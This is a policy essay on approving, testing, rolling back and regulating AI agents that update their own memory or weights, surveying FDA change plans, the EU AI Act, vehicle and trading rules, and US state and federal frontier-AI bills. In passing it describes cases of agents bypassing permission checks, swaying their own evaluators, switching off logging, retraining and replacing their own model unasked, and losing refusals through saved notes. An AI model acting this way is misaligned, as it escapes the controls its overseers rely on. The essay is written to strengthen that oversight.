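An update shouldn't be able to alter the test cases, the scoring, the pass mark, the list of people who may approve updates, the audit log, the signing key or the agent's own permissions. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check, earns a high score, and saves the trick as a reusable skill. A reviewer who sees only "new repair skill" would treat it as an improvement to a tool, although it effectively gives the agent a permission it never had.

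An agent can influence its evaluator in ways that are easy to overlook. If the same model serves as both agent and reviewer, retraining the agent also retrains the reviewer. If the reviewer reads the shared memory store, each note the agent saves there can influence the verdict on the next. And if the agent writes the summary that a manager reads before deciding, it has some control over the decision even when the summary is honest.

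Evaluators sometimes need to change because policies change and tests go out of date. A person should propose such a change, and the operator should introduce it separately from any change to the agent. Before switching, the shop can run the current agent on both the old and new tests, so that nobody mistakes a jump in the score caused by the new test for an improvement in the agent. An agent that finds an error in a test can report it. The person who approves the correction also needs to answer to somebody, and the chain of accountability ends with whoever is legally responsible for the shop.

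This separation is hardest to keep in AI companies, where an agent's job may include working on tests and release software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines a coding agent inside such a company. It defines loss of control as being unable to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes that involve AI, including changes to evaluation and deployment, in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a company could lose control without any dramatic act by a model if agents changed its tests faster than staff could check the changes. A company could still bar an agent from working on the tests used to choose its successor.

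### Matching the approval to the update

No single approver suits every update, so an operator can sort updates by how far they reach, how well the operator could undo them, and whether a person can read them. The highest-risk rating on any one of these criteria determines the level of approval.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it reach? | One user | A small, known group | Everyone, or later versions of the agent |
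| Can the operator undo it? | Yes, by deleting it | Yes, but with some loss or extra work | Some likely effects are permanent |
| Can a person read it? | Yes, and foresee its effects | Yes, but its effects show only in tests | No |

An automatic rule can admit a low-level update, with staff checking a sample later. A medium one needs tests and a person's approval. A high one needs the full tests, a canary release and approval by a member of staff who had no part in proposing it. Here is how four updates in the shop would come out:

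| Update | Reach | Undoing | Reading | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's new delivery address | Low | Low | Low | Automatic rule, once the customer confirms it |
| A script that finds parcels for ten warehouse workers | Medium | Medium | Low | One member of staff, after tests |
| A shared note that refunds earn five stars | High | High | Medium | Independent member of staff, after full tests and a canary |
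| Overnight retraining on five-star conversations | High | High | High | The same |

The delivery address and the refund note are both single lines of text in a memory store, but they fall at opposite ends of the approval scheme. An operator who set one rule for all memory writes would either bother customers about their addresses or let the agent adopt the refund habit.

Few shops could run a canary for every shared note. The agent can instead save these notes in a separate store, and the shop can test a week's worth together as one candidate. Zhou and colleagues note that adopting a change early lets an agent use fresh feedback but may mean relying on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader testing but delays any benefit. A sensible compromise is to let the agent use a lesson immediately in the conversation where it arose but hold it back from everyone else, so that it affects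 only one customer while the evidence is still limited. Even in that conversation, refunds and other permanent actions would need their usual limits.

Ordinary software should assign the level, using facts it can observe, such as which store a note is going to and which tools a script calls. If the agent assigned the level, it would in effect be choosing its own approver. The scheme also needs a limit on the number of low-level updates, because Zhao and colleagues found that memories that were harmless individually made an agent less safe when combined. The shop might treat every 200 automatic updates as one high-level update and test the whole agent before allowing more.

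If nobody replies to a request for approval, the current version should stay in use. Stopping the agent should be easier than changing it, because a mistaken approval can lose the shop money it never gets back, while a mistaken pause loses it some time. Any employee on duty could be allowed to pause the agent or disable its refund tool, even if only a manager can approve a new version.

### Whether agents should change their weights at all

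Some people would avoid the question of approval by not letting agents change themselves. *Agentic System Self-Modification*, guidance from the security company Pillar Security, advises operators to write-protect an agent's code and configuration and to block self-modification while the agent is running. Its example of the danger is an agent that rewrites its own code to switch off logging. The guidance also calls for versioning, audits and approval of changes, so it leaves room for updates from outside the running agent.

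The argument for a ban is strongest for weight changes, because nobody can read them, they reach every user of the model, and the operator can't remove one later without disturbing what came after. In Irregular's experiments, training also removed a safeguard unrelated to the fault. A tiered scheme puts weight changes at the highest level, but that level still relies on tests, which can miss a change nobody thought to look for.

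*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* takes the opposite view and favours models that keep upgrading themselves throughout their lives. A model that can diagnose faults in its own weights may find improvements that people would miss. A ban on self-training also does not prevent people from setting up retraining, which can damage refusals in the same way. The ban may also push learning into memory, and Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer requests for malicious code after only taking notes.

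A ban on direct changes does very little harm to a business like the shop. The agent can still collect examples, suggest a training run, or even carry one out on an isolated copy, as long as it can't put the result into service. Updates are somewhat slower because each new model has to wait for tests and a decision. That delay would do much more harm to a company whose product depends on updates every few hours, and the company would have to show that its automatic gate catches what a person would have caught.

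## What do existing rules require of products that change after approval?

The owner of an online shop can usually decide alone who approves an agent's updates, but makers of medical devices, cars and trading software also have to satisfy regulators. Regulators traditionally judge a product once, before it goes on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US device rules work this way and assume that the product will stay largely the same. Manufacturers often have to apply again when they change a product, which is impractical for software that changes every night.

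Some regulators have therefore stopped reviewing every change. Instead, they approve a list of future changes, certify a manufacturer's update process, or make a named person in the company responsible.

### Approving changes before they exist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests that each must pass. If the manufacturer later makes a listed change exactly as the plan describes, it doesn't need to apply again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced 2024 guidance of the same title.

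One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm in an intensive-care unit when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

In the first part of the plan, the description of modifications, the manufacturer states exactly what will change. Here, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, while the share of real emergencies detected stays within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer also states how often it will release updates, whether software or people will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test individually.

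The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make each change. It has four elements:

- Data: where new cases will come from, how experts will decide the right answers, and how the company will keep test cases away from its developers.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will set off retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- Evaluation: the tests, pass marks and statistical methods.
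- Updating: how the company will install the new version, inform users and watch for problems.

FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. The comparison with the original keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed, as Lonkar's fixed reference version does. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will avoid bias if it reuses test cases.

If a new version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer must normally record the failure and abandon the change. However, Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the manufacturer may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when a test machine breaks, but a manufacturer that looks hard enough for such reasons gets extra chances to pass by luck.

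The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Combinations matter because each rule in the Self-Healing Harness passed its tests individually, but one agent still got worse. However, the manufacturer writes this assessment before making any of the changes, so it can only predict how they will interact.

### What falls outside a plan

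Suppose the retrained alarm turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new authorisation to offer this as a feature, because the plan contains no tests for predictions. FDA's other hypothetical examples draw the line in similar places:

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
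| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for patients with one condition | The same change, tested against a different standard from the planned one |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs |

A planned change must generally keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan itself usually requires another application, so a manufacturer can't lower its own pass mark. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, FDA may treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and can seek to have it seized.

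FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, including continuous learning. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for these updates and discuss them with the agency first, but it doesn't specify what they should be. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, officials confirm that plans are optional and that the guidance applies to generative AI, though it has no recommendations specific to that technology. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), FDA had not authorised any generative AI device as of April 2026.

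*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance sets no accuracy standard for AI judges, which can help choose updates. A newer FDA discussion paper includes a question about how to evaluate a supervisory agent, but doesn't settle what evidence an update needs if an AI judge selected it.

Rollback gets little attention. The 2024 guidance includes a question about whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists rollback criteria as part of a plan under the current guidance. Because the guidance isn't binding, rollback criteria are a recommendation.

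### One plan in use

Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air they can breathe out).

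Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| False alarms, out of 217 | 29 (13.4%) | 26 (12.0%) |

The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. For the share of cases found, the estimated difference was +3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +9.1. Version 2 passed because the lower end of that interval is above −10. It also passed on false alarms.

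A 10-point margin is generous for a program that finds 41% of cases, but version 2 also had to meet version 1's original targets, including finding significantly more than 30% of cases. At the usual 5% significance level, version 2 had to find at least 33 of the 83 cases, only one fewer than version 1 found, so this fixed target protected patients better than the comparison with version 1 did.

The company kept version 1 in service for the 29 of 300 patients who had no breathing measurement. It therefore has a known-good version in regular use, which is better than one that nobody has run for a year.

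The test showed that the update was probably safe to release, but not that it was an improvement, because the difference could be due to chance. The company had also validated version 1 on the same patients, and some of the authors work for the company. Still, this is about the easiest kind of update to judge, because the program answers one yes-or-no question and doctors had established the right answer for every patient.

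### How many devices have plans

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found these plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

The true number of devices with plans may be higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 devices with plans in 2024 alone, out of 168. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025. The two counts total 50, already more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Poor records may explain some of the difference, since FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices conflicted for 9 of the 34 radiology devices in the second study.

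When the 2024 guidance came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray suggested that the numbers might be low partly because a plan takes a lot of work in advance and it was unclear whether updates would reach users any sooner.

Outsiders can't easily check the plans that do exist. Dabek and colleagues found all four elements they looked for in 72% of the plans. In the radiology study, the public summaries described neither continuous performance monitoring nor the thresholds that would trigger retraining. A hospital may have to ask the manufacturer when and why its software will next change.

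### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. The shop's customer-service agent would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants would be.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of a system that moves from supporting a decision to making it automatically.

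For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider fixed it in advance, assessed it at the start and described it in the technical documentation. The provider of the hiring agent could plan to retrain it every week on recruiters' decisions, with limits on how far its rankings may shift. If an update exceeded those limits, the provider would have to consider whether the agent still complied.

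This is similar to an FDA plan, except that for most stand-alone systems no regulator reviews the plan first. The provider judges its own planned changes and decides whether an unplanned one is substantial. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. It is less clear who made the modification when an agent changes itself while working for a customer.

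The Act also says that providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. If the hiring agent favours graduates of one college, recruiters see and hire more of them, and the next round of training uses those hires as evidence that the agent was right. The shop agent's refund habit spreads in the same way, through ratings that its own refunds produced.

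The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. Providers and the businesses that use the systems must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months may be too short for a decline that takes a year to notice. People overseeing the system must be able to stop it, but the Act doesn't require the provider to keep old weights or be able to restore them.

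### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Until the duties apply, a company can retrain a hiring agent every night without meeting them, but it must still obey discrimination and data protection laws.

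Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that updates itself might make such a change and lose the exemption.

The Act's bans on certain uses already apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, two more took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images and not updates.

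Under the EU's separate rules for medical devices, an update may already require a new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the resulting costs often lead manufacturers to sell models that don't change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the device rules. Legislators were still considering the proposal in August 2026.

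### The one-third guideline

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. These duties have applied since August 2025. They include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data.

A company that retrains someone else's model may become the provider of the modified version. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission says this generally happens when the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only its modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for the most capable class of models and 3.3 × 10²² for others.

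Hardly any self-update would come close. Suppose the shop uses a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and retrains it on 10 million tokens of conversations every night. If each token takes the same amount of computing, the shop reaches one third after

5,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 500,000 nights

or about 1,370 years, even if the Commission counted all the nights together.

Computing power is a poor indicator of how much a model's behaviour has changed, though it is easy to measure and the guideline spares small businesses a lot of paperwork. The smaller model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* ruined itself without any ordinary training. Changes to memory or instructions use no training computation, so the guideline doesn't cover them.

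### Certifying how a carmaker handles updates

Under UN Regulation 156, an approval authority inspects a vehicle manufacturer's system for managing software updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must show that it can identify every software version, determine which vehicles an update suits, check how the update affects other systems, and protect the update from tampering. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024.

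The manufacturer then decides how to handle each update. If an update doesn't affect anything the authority approved, such as steering or braking, the manufacturer can release it without asking the authority. Otherwise, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval.

An identification number links the car to its approval. For steering, which falls under Regulation 79, it's called R79SWIN. The manufacturer must change the number when new steering software leads to a new or extended approval, and an inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port. The number covers only the software relevant to that approval, so a radio update doesn't change it.

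The shop might want a similar number for its refund rules, one that stays the same when the agent only learns to write friendlier emails. This works only if the parts that handle refunds and emails are separate. In a language model, the same weights produce both the emails and the refund decisions, and a note about keeping customers happy could affect both.

Regulation 156 is unusual in directly addressing rollback. If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not protect a driver from an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle brake too late.

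### Naming the person who approved it

Under EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, investment firms must test a trading algorithm before first using or substantially updating it. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. For every material change to the software, the firm must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. An agent's audit log needs nearly the same fields, though the regulation is written as though a person makes every change.

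The firm must also release the algorithm cautiously, with limits set in advance on the number of instruments it trades, the size and number of its orders, and the markets it uses. This resembles a canary release. The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, though this "kill functionality" doesn't reverse completed trades.

Stopping a system can be safer than rolling it back. In late July 2012, engineers at the US trading firm Knight Capital began installing new code but missed one of eight servers. On 1 August, a disused function on that server began sending orders. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff then removed the new code from the other seven, which activated the old function there too. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

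Banks also use models to estimate losses and set prices. Under model-risk principles in force since May 2024, the Bank of England expects large banks to list their models, rank them by risk and have people independent of the developers validate them. The principles also cover the models that recalibrate themselves as new data arrives. Such a model can keep its approved method while its numbers change every day, so the bank has to monitor its results as well as review its design.

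### The five designs compared

| Rules | What gets approval | Who decides | What triggers a new review | Is a way back required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | The product and a plan for changing it | FDA | A significant change outside the plan, or a failure to follow it | No, but FDA asks about it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The product, with any planned changes | Usually the provider, or an outside body for some products | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | No, but people must be able to stop the system |
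| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer's update process, alongside the vehicle | An approval authority | An effect on approved features, or an expired certificate | Yes for failed wireless updates, unless the vehicle enters a safe state |
| EU trading rules | Each new or substantially updated algorithm | A person chosen by the firm's senior management | A substantial update; the firm also reviews its systems yearly | No, but the firm must be able to cancel open orders |
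| Bank of England principles | The model and its uses | The bank, after independent validation | A material change or poor results | No, but the bank can restrict the model's use |

None of these rules requires a company to be able to restore an earlier version after an update installs correctly but makes the product behave badly, which is probably the most important case for a self-updating agent.

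### Whether the rules work

There is little evidence that any of these rules makes products that change after approval safer. Studies of FDA plans count them and check how complete they are, but don't measure whether patients do better. The AI Act's rules on modification don't apply yet, so their effects can't be measured. Regulation 156 makes it possible to find out which approved software a car is running, but that doesn't show that the rule reduces accidents.

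Finance has some real failures to learn from. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion of shares instead of $58 million. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and that an algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. The limits and the cancellation reduced the damage, although better controls would have blocked the whole order. This is only one case, and the mistake was in the order, not in an update to the algorithm.

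Researchers disagree about which AI systems change plans can cover. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats the plans as the key mechanism for medical AI at every stage, from ordinary retraining to agents that improve themselves. Freyer and colleagues argue that plans work only for changes a manufacturer can anticipate, which excludes open-ended learning, and that the EU proposal doesn't address agentic systems. In its guidance, FDA asks for a short list of specific changes with a test for each, which supports Freyer and colleagues' view. An operator can't write such a list for an agent that learns from whatever its customers say, but could plan for narrow kinds of change, such as updates to suppliers' return periods.

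FDA and the AI Act both rely on a product's intended purpose to decide when a change needs another review, and this is hard to apply to a general agent. It works for Fibresolve, which diagnoses one disease. If the shop defined its agent's purpose as serving customers, almost no update would change that purpose, and the refund habit would never trigger a new review on that ground. If the shop listed every task instead, the agent would need a review each time it learned something useful. Regulation 156 depends less on a single purpose, but it still requires a list of approved features and a reliable way to tell which of them an update affects. A carmaker can often tell from the car's design, but the operator of a general agent has to find out by testing.

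## What could regulators require of self-updating agents?

Three American states have laws covering frontier AI, meaning the most capable and costly models. The laws apply to a model based on the computing power used to train it, whatever people use it for, so the states did not have to define a general agent's purpose. Their rule about changed models suits occasional releases better than retraining every few hours.

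### What the state laws ask when a model changes

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The three laws use almost identical wording on changed models (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

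All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but nobody has to approve the report or the model. The report gives the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage.

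The laws don't define a substantial modification, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out for Illinois. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company that retrains a model every five hours could conclude that no single version differs enough from the last, and publish nothing until its next major release. It could also set a strict test. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

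Retraining does count towards the 10²⁶ threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ calculations and each update adds 10²¹. The model becomes a frontier model after

(10²⁶ − 9.9 × 10²⁵) / 10²¹ = 1,000 updates

or about seven months at one update every five hours.

Memory is probably outside the rule on modified versions, since the laws define a model by its training and a memory store is separate from the trained model. The laws apply to memory only indirectly. For example, a large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, which something in the model's memory could cause. The online shop has no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't treat companies that only use or build on other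 companies' models as frontier developers.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. The report must include the date and a short description, but it doesn't have to identify the version involved. The incident category for unauthorised changes to a model's weights applies only if the change leads to death or injury. In Irregular's experiment, an agent retrained and replaced its own model without being told to, and that change would not have met the condition.

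Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Developers must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but they don't have to keep old weights, so an inspector could have the audit report for a version that nobody can run. New York may be the easiest place to close such gaps, because the office that administers its law can consider further reporting requirements without a new act.

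### The bills before Congress

Three major frontier AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first of the three proposals in July. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is to oversee both the development and deployment of frontier AI, which leaves room for rules on updates between releases. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the July bill, describes licensed private organisations that would assess developers. A later revision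 by Representative Lori Trahan is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Its effect on self-updating models depends on what counts as a release. If every checkpoint counts, a company that produces one every five hours would need 1,752 approvals a year. If only major releases count, the company could get one model approved and gradually retrain it into a different one.

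The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Act seems the best suited to continuous updates, because an evaluator inside the company could follow changes between releases. However, a limit on capability growth would miss many harmful updates, because an agent can become harmful without becoming more capable, as the shop's agent does when it starts giving away refunds.

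### Approving a model that changes every five hours

Suppose a regulator assigns three people to each new version for a week, or 120 working hours. For one product, that comes to

1,752 × 120 = 210,240 hours a year

which is full-time work for about 117 people, at 1,800 hours each.

The regulator could review one version a month instead. The company would then keep an approved version in service for a month while it trained the next one on users' responses. By the end of the month, those responses would come from a model quite unlike the one in training, and Cursor's engineers expect such older data to make training more likely to overshoot. Slow approval could therefore make the updates worse.

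An automated government test would be faster. The regulator could keep the questions secret and return only a pass or a fail. But the company would still learn a lot about the test from 1,752 results a year, so the regulator would need a steady supply of new questions. It is more practical to approve the limits within which a model may change, or the process that produces the changes.

### Seven possible duties

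Regulators could combine several duties, and most of them have a precedent in the rules for medical devices, cars or trading software.

| Duty | How an inspector could check it | Who could not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within pre-approved limits | Test the current version against a fixed earlier one | Operators who can't measure what they have promised to preserve |
| Certify the update process | Trace randomly chosen updates from proposal to release | One-person firms, if the rule demands a separate approver |
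| Keep old versions | Request random versions and check their hashes | Businesses that rent a model and can't copy its weights |
| Roll back within a set time | Time an unannounced drill | Businesses whose vendor has withdrawn the old model |
| Keep a tamper-evident log | Compare the log with hashes that the regulator already holds | Operators whose vendor hides its updates from them |
| Name the version in incident reports | Match the identifier to the log and a saved copy | Operators whose vendor changes the model without notice |
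| Make no unapproved changes to weights | Compare the running weights with an approved list | Companies on a five-hour cycle, if only people can approve |

Pre-approved limits would catch a slow decline in any metric they cover. For a general agent, the plan could list what must stay the same instead of every permitted change. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that may propose new skills but may not change its security tests or expand its own permissions. The main burdens are running the tests and negotiating the limits with a regulator.

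Certification would catch skipped tests and agents that approve their own updates, but not a bad update that passed every step. If 2% of a year's updates had skipped a required test, an inspector who traced 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is harder to judge whether the tests were good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules depend on methods that don't exist yet. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors, so the auditors will have to start anyway.

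Regulators could require companies to keep old versions of an agent. This wouldn't prevent harm directly, but an investigator may need the exact version that caused an incident. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing a year of checkpoints saved every five hours from a trillion-parameter model would cost about $36,000 a month, which a company able to retrain such a model can afford. The requirement would also need an exception for data that users have asked the company to delete.

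A rollback deadline would limit how long a fault continues after someone finds it. One successful drill is weak evidence that a company's other saved versions work. If 10% of them no longer work, five randomly chosen ones will all restore correctly 59% of the time, and an inspector needs to try 29 for a 95% chance of finding a failure. Drills take staff time and spare machines. Being able to shut a model down is a more modest requirement. The California State Assembly considered making developers disclose whether they could do so in a critical incident, but SB 53 as enacted doesn't list this among the contents of its reports. Neither duty recovers money the agent has already spent, so Lonkar's warning about outside actions applies to both.

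A tamper-evident log would expose a company that rewrote its records after an accident. The company could send the regulator the log's latest hash every day, which costs almost nothing. The company could still omit a change from the log, so inspectors would also have to compare the log with the running agent.

Regulators could require incident reports to name the agent's version, using an identifier that covers memory as well as weights. A regulator could then notice that three unrelated shops had the same problem after the same vendor's update. This is probably the easiest requirement to meet, and it takes minutes if the operator already numbers its versions.

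A ban on unapproved weight changes would forbid what Irregular's agent did, but it wouldn't cover changes to memory. How disruptive it would be depends on what counts as approval. A five-hour cycle would be very difficult to run if a person had to approve each version, but it could continue if approval came from an automatic gate that the agent can't control.

### Many small changes

Under the state laws, much depends on which earlier version a developer uses for comparison. Suppose a developer treats a modification as substantial when the model refuses two percentage points fewer harmful requests, and each update costs 0.05 points. Compared with the version just before it, no update ever reaches two points. Compared with the version in the last published report, the total reaches two points after

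2 / 0.05 = 40 updates

or a little over eight days.

A regulator could define a substantial modification by how much the agent has changed since the last version its developer reported on. The developer might then publish frequent, uninformative reports to reset the comparison, so the rule should also set a limit on change from an older version that stays fixed as the reference for a year or more.

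Adding up measured losses isn't enough by itself. Gong and colleagues list the combined effect of updates to memory, weights and permissions as an open problem. Testing the whole agent on a fixed schedule, such as every 90 days, would catch some of the changes that never cross a numerical limit.

### Memory, open weights and liability

A personal assistant with a million users and a separate memory for each is in effect a million different agents. No regulator could approve them all, and most users wouldn't want an inspector reading their assistant's notes. The company could instead test a random sample of memory stores automatically. It should report the share that make the assistant unsafe rather than an average score. If 1% of stores do, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

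Open-weight models raise a different problem, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. When a user retrains a copy, it isn't obvious who should be responsible for the result. The Illinois General Assembly considered an amendment under which the original developer would not count as the frontier developer when an unaffiliated person modified its model, but the final act doesn't include that language. The user who retrained the copy will almost never have used enough computing power to qualify as a frontier developer.

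It would be more practical to place the duties on whoever runs the modified model for other people, because they can keep versions, switch the agent off and limit what it does. Regulators cannot realistically inspect someone who retrains a model at home and uses it alone. If a model would be very dangerous after retraining, regulators have to act before the developer publishes its weights.

Liability is hardest to settle when a user's own data caused the change. Suppose someone tells a hosted assistant to pay their brother's invoices without asking for confirmation. The assistant turns this into a general rule about family members, and later pays a forged invoice with a cousin's name on it. The company should bear most of the loss here, because it built the software that broadened the instruction and, unlike the user, could have tested how the assistant generalises. This reasoning would not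 protect a user who deliberately taught the assistant to commit fraud.

Current and proposed laws settle only parts of this. New York's act gives injured people no new right to sue, and lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help a stranger harmed by the assistant, but not necessarily its user. Whatever the rule, a court would need to know which data led to the change. If the company failed to keep that record, it seems fair to presume that it caused the change until it shows otherwise.

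### Objections to regulation

When a security fix has to wait for approval, users can be exposed for longer than they would be by the fault the approval rule is meant to prevent. Letting companies release emergency fixes before approval mostly solves this problem, provided they test each fix soon afterwards. The regulator should also track how often companies use this exception, since a company that calls half of its updates emergencies is probably avoiding the normal checks.

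New duties also favour large firms. If compliance costs $150,000 a year, that is 15% of revenue for a business earning $1 million and 0.03% for one earning $500 million. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics object to a federal proposal's audits and data-sharing requirements. The state laws exempt smaller developers from their most expensive duties, but legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. For ordinary harm, an agent's permissions are a better guide to how much control it needs than its developer's revenue. For example, a small firm's agent with access to bank accounts needs more control than a large firm's agent that recommends films.

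There is a good case for letting each industry's regulator set its own tests and safety limits for self-updating agents. A medical regulator, for example, knows much better than a general AI office what a ventilator must never do. Some would leave all other rules to these regulators too, but one model update can reach a hospital, a bank and a shop on the same day, and each regulator may see only some of the resulting incidents. A common rule on version names and incident reports would help them compare cases.

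Others think continuous self-updating should wait until someone can audit it properly. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced bills that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A US House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The case for waiting is strong for systems that could cause irreversible harm, particularly while auditors lack good methods. But a moratorium needs to define carefully which changes it covers. A ban on every lasting change would stop the shop's agent from remembering a delivery address, while an agent barred only from changing its weights could keep acquiring bad habits through memory.

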